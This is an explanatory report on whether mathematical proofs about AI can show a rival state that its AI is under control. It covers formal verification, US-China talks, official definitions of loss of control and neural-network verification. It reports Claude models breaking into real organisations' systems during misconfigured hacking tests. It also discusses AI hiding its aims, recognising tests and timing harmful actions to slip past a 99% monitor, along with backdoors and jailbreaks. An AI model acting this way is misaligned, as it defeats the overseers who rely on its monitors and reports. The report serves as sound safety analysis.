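# Can proofs of narrow properties support a state's claim that its AI is under control?

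## What does it mean to prove something about an AI system, and why would states want such proofs?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case that a model of the system covers. Chip designers have used it routinely since about 2000, and one team of programmers wrote an operating-system kernel called seL4 together with proofs of its properties, which took enormous effort. More recently, a group of AI researchers has argued that the same methods could keep powerful AI systems within safe limits. Some of them also argue that, because anyone can check a proof, proofs about AI could serve as evidence between parties who do not trust one another. States are the obvious candidates, because a government that worries about loss of control in a rival country, meaning AI systems that act outside human control and over which people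 cannot readily regain control, would want stronger evidence than the rival's assurances.

Researchers can prove exact but limited claims about AI systems. For example, they can prove that a network's output stays below some value, or that small changes to an input leave its decision unchanged. These are narrow properties. A state's claim that its AI is under control is far broader, and it is not obvious how proofs of narrow properties could establish it.

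### Models, systems and specifications

A current AI model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using a very large number of adjustable values that its developers set by training it on data. An AI system is the model plus everything built around it, including the software that turns requests into numbers, the tools and files that the outputs can reach, the filters, the monitors and the hardware. A proof about one may not hold for the other, because a system can block most of an erratic model's outputs, or connect a well-behaved model to machinery that lets those outputs do damage.

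Suppose a neural network controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank. Nobody can predict what the network will request, so the engineers put a short program between the network and the tank's inlet valve. At step t, the tank contains x(t) litres and the network requests u(t) litres. The program lets in a(t) litres, the smaller of u(t) and the room left in the tank, 100 − x(t). The engineers want the tank never to overflow, which they write formally as x(t) ≤ 100 for every t. A formal statement of the property to be proved is called a specification.

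To prove it they also need a description of the tank. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t) − d(t), where d(t) ≥ 0 is the water that people draw off. This equation is a world model, the mathematical description of the environment that the proof relies on. The tank starts at or below 100 litres. If x(t) ≤ 100, then x(t+1) ≤ x(t) + (100 − x(t)) − d(t) ≤ 100. The condition is therefore an invariant, because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The level never passes 100 litres, whatever the network requests.

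Testing could never cover all those cases. The proof also doesn't require understanding the network, which could be badly trained or even malicious, because the guarantee comes from the small program at the valve. But the engineers have proved something about an equation. If the tank has no lid and it rains, water enters that the equation doesn't account for, and the real tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. "No water enters except through the valve" is a bridging assumption, an unproved premise needed to get from the theorem to a claim about the world.

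### Hard to find, easy to check

Showing that 8,051 is not prime takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, but only one multiplication if someone gives you the factors 83 and 97. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can occupy clusters of computers for weeks, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. The recipient doesn't need to judge the sender's motives, because 83 and 97 multiply to 8,051 no matter who supplied them.

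Proofs are generally harder to find than to check. A formal language with k symbols has kⁿ strings of length n, any of which might be the proof, so the search grows exponentially with length. To check a candidate, a program only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long. It runs in time proportional to the length of the proof and can check any proof in the standard foundations of mathematics. A proof certificate is a record of a proof that another party can check in this way without trusting whoever produced it.

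A suspicious government could have its own engineers write such a checker and run it on its own computers. The checker can confirm that the proof establishes a certain statement, but people would still have to read the theorem and judge whether that statement is the one they care about. For example, the factors 83 and 97 prove that 8,051 is not prime, but they don't show whether 8,053 is prime.

### Two meanings of "verification"

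Formal verification produces a theorem about a mathematical object, but in arms control "verification" means checking whether another state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors count missiles, satellites photograph silos, and analysts compare what they see with what the other side has declared. They must then judge, under uncertainty, whether its government is cheating.

Proving a property of an AI system is not enough to verify a state's claim about its AI, nor is it always necessary. A flawless proof about a system that a government has disclosed gives no information about a second system that it has hidden, and arms inspectors have done useful work for decades without proving any theorems. In this report, the prover state makes a claim about its own AI, and the verifier state checks that claim using proofs or any other evidence it can get.

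### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest proposal for building AI safety on formal guarantees, a family of approaches it names guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing can show that a model has a flaw, but testers who find none may have missed it. They recall that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also assume that the test inputs resemble those in use, which fails if a system can recognise a test and behave well only there. And a developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know the trigger. A company testing its own product may regard that risk as remote, but a state verifying another state's AI could not.

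Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier, which here means a procedure rather than a country, produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the tank example, the world model is the equation, the specification is the inequality, and the verifier is the short argument by steps. The guarantee applies to the whole system of AI agent, software and hardware, much as the tank's safety depended on the program at the valve.

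The definition allows a set of world models because the true dynamics of the world are uncertain. A typical guarantee is that, for every model M in the set, the probability under M that the system violates the specification is at most ε. If ε is zero and the proof is sound, the system never violates the specification in any of the modelled worlds.

Weaker guarantees also count, and the differences between them would matter to a rival state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, who co-authored the 2024 paper, distinguishes several grades of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time. A sound bound might establish that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A proof of convergence establishes only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran long enough.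 Ammann concedes that the estimate cannot be relied on at any given time, because the computation may not yet have found some way the system could fail. A verifying state that received a certificate of convergence would therefore have proof that the method is sound in the long run, but no firm figure for the risk today.

Dalrymple and colleagues also say that the world model should cover all the potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate them, which means allowing everything the real system can do and perhaps more. For the tank, the model would have to include rain. For an AI that converses with people about anything, it would have to include a good part of human life. Ammann does not think the approach is promising there, because natural language is so open a domain that a formal specification of safety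 looks intractable. She expects it to work better for power grids, supply chains and other things that scientists already understand well.

### From distrust of machines to distrust of states

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extending proof-carrying code to AI. In proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 computer science thesis, a program comes with a proof that running it will meet certain requirements. Under their proposal, an AI whose workings people cannot understand would have to supply a safety proof for the actions it recommends, and secure hardware would not run any code that lacked one. People could accept such a proof without knowing whether the AI that wrote it was friendly, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

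The same reasoning applies if the untrusted author is a government. Ammann writes, though not specifically about states, that guaranteed safe AI can produce assurances that outsiders can audit "without requiring mutual trust between the relevant parties". Her examples are modest, such as a proof that a computing cluster has not exceeded an agreed number of operations during a training run. She adds that the parties could do the checking with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone could show that they know the factors of a large number without disclosing them. Ammann argues that outsiders would find an assurance based on tests much harder to believe unless the developer also shared a good deal of commercially and strategically sensitive data. This may be the strongest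 attraction of proofs for rival governments, since the details that would make a test credible are often the ones they most want to keep secret.

Her argument only works, however, if the parties can formalise the property they want to agree on, and control is much harder to write as a formula than a count of operations. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, doubts that proofs will come close to establishing control. He argues that if nobody can guarantee that a drone will never hurt anyone, there is even less reason to expect guarantees against loss of control. Ammann replies that she never claimed to solve all AI risk. She proposes a secure container for AI systems within a certain range of ability, and she thinks that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage. They disagree about how much proofs can achieve, but neither holds that a proof of one narrow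 property would amount to control.

Proofs are also harder to use between states. A person who demands a proof from an AI in their own data centre chooses the specification and knows which computer will run the code. A state verifying another state's AI may have to negotiate the specification, and because the computers belong to the other side, it also has to ask whether the certificate describes the machine it is worried about.

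### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Control of AI is now discussed at the highest level of diplomacy. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, told the UN Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's president Xi Jinping said at the White House a day later that AI development should always be under human control. Xi's statement is close to Bengio's but leaves out "demonstrably", the word that would require evidence. President Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

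Officials of the two countries held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders' summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but on 26 September both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and another dialogue in November. The Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) described China's one-page statement as "light on details".

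US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent filled in some of the details before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two governments would use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, they had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

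Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Reuters report of the interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), relies on his account and cites no joint text. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the planned dialogue as a separate session. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month.

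As officials and reporters have described these steps, none of them obliges either state to prove anything, whether by mathematical proof or by inspection. The incident line depends on each side choosing to report its own accidents. Sharing test methods does not commit either side to sharing results. Roytburg reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further at the Security Council by proposing that states start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for verifying each other's commitments. That would be treaty verification, but it is still only a proposal.

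Suppose one of the two governments wanted to back the Shenzhen understanding with a proof. Its engineers could write a specification requiring that a piece of launch software never send a firing command unless it has received a valid code from a human officer's key. If the program were small, they could plausibly prove that it meets the specification and give the certificate to the other government, which could verify it with its own checker. The other government would then know that this program requires the code. It would not know whether the officer had any real basis for judging the recommendation on the screen, or whether the country had other launch software that required no code, and it would have learned nothing about AI outside the armed forces. What would have to be added to a narrow proof like this before it followed that the country's AI is under control?

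## What would a rival state need to know before it believed that AI was under control?

Governments have not agreed on what it means for a country's AI to be under control. Several official documents describe loss of control, but they define it differently, and what a rival state asked for would depend on its own definition.

### How official texts describe loss of control

Some 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. If a trading program runs out of control for an hour and an engineer then unplugs it, that is an accident, but not a loss of control in this sense.

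The European Union's threshold is lower. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers any risk that people will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under that wording, a model that ignored one shutdown command in every thousand would be a problem even if an engineer could always cut its power. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess this risk, as well as the risks of weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

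In 2024, China's most influential AI standards body published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, released in September 2025. An official at China's national computer emergency response centre said that the new version aimed at a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A foreign negotiator would have to ask what "controllable" means there, because Chinese regulators in the 2010s used "secure and controllable" in an unrelated sense, for computer equipment that did not leave the country dependent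 on foreign suppliers.

Scientists from China and the West have instead named AI behaviour that nobody should allow. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in 2024, they recommended red lines for AI development, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Inspectors could look for a breach of that rule without first agreeing on what counts as loss of control. The group met in Venice later that year and wrote, in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, that loss of human control could be catastrophic and that the science needed to control advanced AI systems did not yet exist.

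Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concentrate on what might come before a loss of control, and treat AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning. They also point out that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the human operators may struggle to understand their own oversight system. This could happen at a company even if none of its models had disobeyed anyone.

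The texts also leave room for disagreement about how quickly control would be lost. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine people's control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising real oversight. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects control to slip away gradually as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Its *Q&A* (2026) borrows the phrase "Gradually, and then suddenly" from Hemingway's line about how people go bankrupt.

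A rival state that fears a sudden loss of control would want to inspect barriers and emergency stops. If it fears a gradual loss, it has much less to inspect, because there may be no particular day when the claim "our AI is under control" becomes false. A government could truthfully report no incidents every year while its officials handed over more and more decisions that they could not easily take back. A proof that a model never leaves its permitted channels would not reveal this, because the officials themselves would be opening the channels.

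### What the claim contains

Suppose a government announces that its AI is under control. Whichever definition its rival prefers, the rival would want to establish at least six things:

- The claim covers every relevant system.
- The systems cannot act outside the channels that people have permitted.
- People can stop the systems and correct them.
- The systems are not pursuing hidden aims.
- All of this stays true as developers retrain the systems and the systems grow more capable.
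- The people in charge would notice if any of it stopped being true.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so moderate confidence in each does not give much confidence in the whole. If the rival is 95% sure of each one, the chance that all six are true could be as low as 1 − 6 × 0.05, or 70%. If the six are independent, it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The rival would have to be more than 99% sure of each to guarantee 95% overall. That is a demanding standard even for claims that can be stated exactly, and it is far from clear that all six can be.

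The systems that worry a rival most may be ones that the public has never used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the American AI company published in August, covers unreleased models as well as released ones, and one of them appears only as "Model 2". A government would have to vouch for the systems held by every AI company on its territory and by its own army and intelligence services. The rival would still have to wonder whether there were systems that nobody had declared.

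Permitted channels are harder to define than they look. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A guarantee that the model would use only approved connections would have held even in those 9 runs, because the internet connection was allowed.

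Stopping a system is also different from correcting it. In the water tank example, someone can close the valve, and at worst people go without water for a while. If AI systems run a country's hospitals, ports and electricity grid, the off switch may work perfectly and yet be too harmful to use. The people in charge would then need a way to repair a system while it runs, or to replace it with one that works. This is one way a state could gradually lose control even though every off switch still works.

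Hidden aims matter a great deal because real barriers and off switches are imperfect, and a system with such aims may try to get past them. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions. If a system makes mistakes at random, its operators will almost certainly catch it early and can fix the fault. But a system that has its own aim and can tell when the monitor is likely to miss something can wait for those occasions, so the 99% rate is much less reassuring.

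Researchers do not yet have a good way to rule this out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from tests of alignment, meaning how far a model's aims match what its developers intend, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a related concern in a March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, where it thought that the models' awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

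Everything on the list is harder to establish because AI systems keep changing. Retraining changes a model's numbers, so a result about one version may not apply to the next. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. By the end of a six-month inspection, the developer might already have replaced the system being inspected. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

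The last item concerns people and organisations more than machines. Somebody has to read the alerts, understand them and have the authority to act. If an AI does the monitoring, people also have to know whether it works. Anthropic's report includes a review of the company's risk assessment by Claude, its own model. That review may well catch mistakes, but a foreign government would hardly accept it as independent.

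### Honest mistakes

A government that declares its AI to be under control may sincerely believe this and be wrong, and no simple count would reveal the error. In ordinary arms control, the state making a declaration usually knows the truth. A government that declares 500 missiles knows roughly how many it owns, and the other side mainly worries that it is lying. Honest errors do occur, for example in accounts of nuclear material, but a careful government can find most of them by counting again.

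Anthropic has published two examples of this kind of mistake. The first concerns hacking tests an outside partner built for the company. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the model was online. In four cases it broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents and announced them in July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff came across a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

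The July announcement was sincere but incomplete. Anthropic discovered the omission partly because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, which is a good argument for outside checks even when nobody suspects a lie.

The second example concerns filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and how Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had published in February when it disclosed this. The company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misuse by people is a different danger from loss of control, but a rival would fear the same failure, in which the people in charge believe a safeguard is in place when it is not. Both examples are public because Anthropic chose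 to publish them. A more secretive developer, or a military laboratory, might make the same mistakes without any outsider hearing of them.

Evidence that a government is sincere doesn't show that its AI is under control. Suppose a spy records a minister privately telling colleagues that it is. In a dispute over missiles, a similar private assurance would be excellent evidence that the government is not cheating, but here the recording shows only that the minister believes the claim. Defectors' accounts, intercepted messages and sacrifices a government makes to prove its good faith have the same weakness. The rival has to learn about the systems themselves, or about how reliable the other side's methods are.

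An honest government wants to find its own mistakes and might welcome a rival's help, whereas a cheating government wants inspections to fail. The two sides could compare test methods or report accidents to each other, as Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss. But if both use the same tests, they may miss the same flaw and wrongly reassure each other. The AI itself could also be deceptive. Casper and Mindermann want tests that still work on a model that hides harmful abilities or conceals its aims when it can tell that it is being tested. A government could unknowingly pass on such a model's deception, so the state checking its claims would have to guard against deception even if it trusted every official it dealt with.

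### Controlled by whom?

A rival also has reason to fear AI that obeys perfectly. An army whose AI systems never malfunction and always follow orders is safer from accidents but more dangerous to its enemies. The proof about launch software described earlier would help to rule out an unauthorised launch by the machine, but the other side could not use it to learn what the officer with the launch key intends.

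Limits on what a state may do with its AI address the fear of attack, while the fear of accident calls for a different agreement, one that provides evidence of control. Negotiators who confuse the two fears could increase the fear of attack, because detailed evidence that a system is reliable may also show that it would make a good weapon. The six claims above concern only loss of control, so a rival could accept all of them and still be just as afraid of an attack by the government that made them.

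### What outsiders have learned inside one company

Some of the best evidence on these questions comes from Anthropic's August report and METR's reviews of it. Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

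So a good deal depends on whether Anthropic would have found the misalignment. The company acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and ran no tests of their own for the review, so they were judging the company's account of its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it did neither. The reviewers made only minor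 changes after hearing its comments, and none of these changes altered their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

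METR's reason for its verdict, the models' limited capability, matters more to a rival than the verdict itself. Limited capability is a good reason to think that a catastrophe is unlikely this year, but it does not establish that the models lack hidden aims or that people could stop them, and it becomes a weaker reason as models become more capable. METR gave Anthropic a favourable answer about the danger at that time but left open most of what a rival would mean by control.

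Closer access has helped reviewers to some extent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. For a later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that automates AI research, but it found a specific point on which the company might have been wrong: it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. That review covers a different danger from the October review, so comparing the two doesn't cleanly show how much the extra access helped.

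METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research speed on the same day, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed and describe them in general terms, but readers had to decide how far to trust METR.

A rival state would be in a weaker position than any of these reviewers. It would probably have only the public documents, and Anthropic's reason for withholding the rest applies especially to a government whose own companies are trying to catch up. It could not assume that the prover state had picked an evaluator willing to publish bad news. It would also need to know about every important developer and the armed forces, whereas METR examined one company that had invited it.

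Spies might get a rival state some of the evidence it isn't shown. But according to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. A rival that obtained all of it would face the same uncertainty.

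## What can be proved about a neural network's outputs?

A theorem about one neural network has only one interpretation, while evidence about a whole company's AI can have several plausible ones, but the theorem covers a much narrower question.

A trained network computes a function f. Researchers usually choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, then try to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A verification tool may return a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It may also run out of time and return neither.

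Most of the narrow properties that researchers verify this way are output bounds or robustness properties. An output bound requires that f(x) ≤ c for every x in X. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that predict how to operate an electricity grid. The specifications limit how far the predictions can break the grid's operating rules, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line, when demand varies within a given range.

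Robustness means that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given one. An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the highest-scoring one. If it labels a photograph x₀ "cat", X contains every image whose colour values all lie within ε of those in x₀, and Y contains every list of scores in which "cat" is still highest. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each value change by one step. People can't see such a difference, but an attacker can sometimes compute one that changes the label, and random testing rarely finds it.

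### A network with two neurons

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and it computes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The ReLU function, max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The task is to prove an upper bound on y.

Interval arithmetic follows ranges through the network one step at a time. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but no input brings y near 2, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each neuron but ignores that both depend on x₂.

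Bounding h₁ and h₂ with straight lines keeps some of that information. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5. Researchers call this method bound propagation, whether it carries intervals or lines from layer to layer. It works on a sound overapproximation of the network, so any bound it proves also holds for the network.

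To get the exact answer, split the inputs according to the sign inside each ReLU:

- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0, so y = h₂ ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 1, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1.

So y never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the tool computes a bound, stops if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits the problem and does the same for each part. It needed three cases instead of four because the simple bound was already good enough for x₁ < x₂.

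The amount of work depends on the claim as well as the network. Lines alone prove that y ≤ 1.6, without splitting. A single input disproves the claim that y ≤ 0.9.

### Why exact answers can take so long

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one, so verification is practical only if the bounds can rule out many combinations at once. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

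Building a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Edoardo Manino did this for a set of test problems that Ladner and colleagues describe. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. Each input stands for one variable. Half of the network computes whether the clauses hold, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve every such puzzle fast. In practice, many cases are much easier than the worst case. Four tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables.

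The difficulty also affects what one party can show another. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. But nobody knows how to always give short evidence that no counterexample exists, and most complexity theorists believe it is impossible. A proof certificate from branch and bound may have to cover every case the tool split off, so it can be enormous even though each line is easy to check.

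### From collision avoidance to large image classifiers

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, 300 neurons and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

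In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the overall winner often needed only about two seconds. The property was false in 47 of the cases. Each proof concerns a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how they move afterwards, so proving that they will also requires a model of the environment.

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The tool combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

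SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without branching. It produced 544 proofs, a little over a quarter of the winner's total. The gap is a rough measure of how much branching contributes, but it somewhat exaggerates the benefit because the designers of several problem sets had removed cases that plain bound propagation could prove.

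The winner's results on seven of the problem sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
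| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The winner proved every case on VGGNet16 but only 123 of 200 on the vision transformers, even though VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters, or adjustable values. This is partly because transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The cases also differ. Some VGGNet16 cases change only a single pixel, and the time limits for VGGNet16 averaged 20 minutes per case, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers.

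VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. Researchers have computed exact output bounds for randomly generated networks of up to 67 million parameters, about half the size of VGGNet16, though many of those parameters were zero.

The tools make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, in a problem set where the designers had hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, but it is hard to tell whether it was right because the designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with no incorrect results, is largely the work of an AI. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

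A foreign government would therefore want a proof certificate. VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to provide one when they report that a property holds, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring it as a longer-term goal.

Rounding creates another gap. Many verification methods treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. Different machines or software versions may round differently, so an output very close to the edge of Y can fall on either side. The competition's organisers fixed one software version and accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than 0.0001, but did not let these overturn another tool's proof. This makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle which answer is right in borderline cases. A state that relied on such a proof would need either a bridging assumption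 that rounding never matters or a tool that accounts for rounding, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on ordinary processors.

### Certified accuracy

A robustness certificate covers one image and its near neighbours. To judge a whole classifier, researchers measure its certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that it labels correctly and provably still labels correctly after any permitted change.

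Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers so that tools could verify them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one network labelled 83.5% of the unaltered test images correctly. With changes of up to 2/255 allowed, its certified accuracy was 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. So a developer who wants proofs against larger changes may have to accept more mistakes on ordinary images. Across the six networks, the tool failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

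Certified accuracy is an exact count for the test images but only an estimate for new images, and the estimate holds only if they resemble those in the test set.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Its user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. The procedure as a whole is a new, "smoothed" classifier. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the original network gives the leading label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier's decision cannot change within a distance

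R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the input. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

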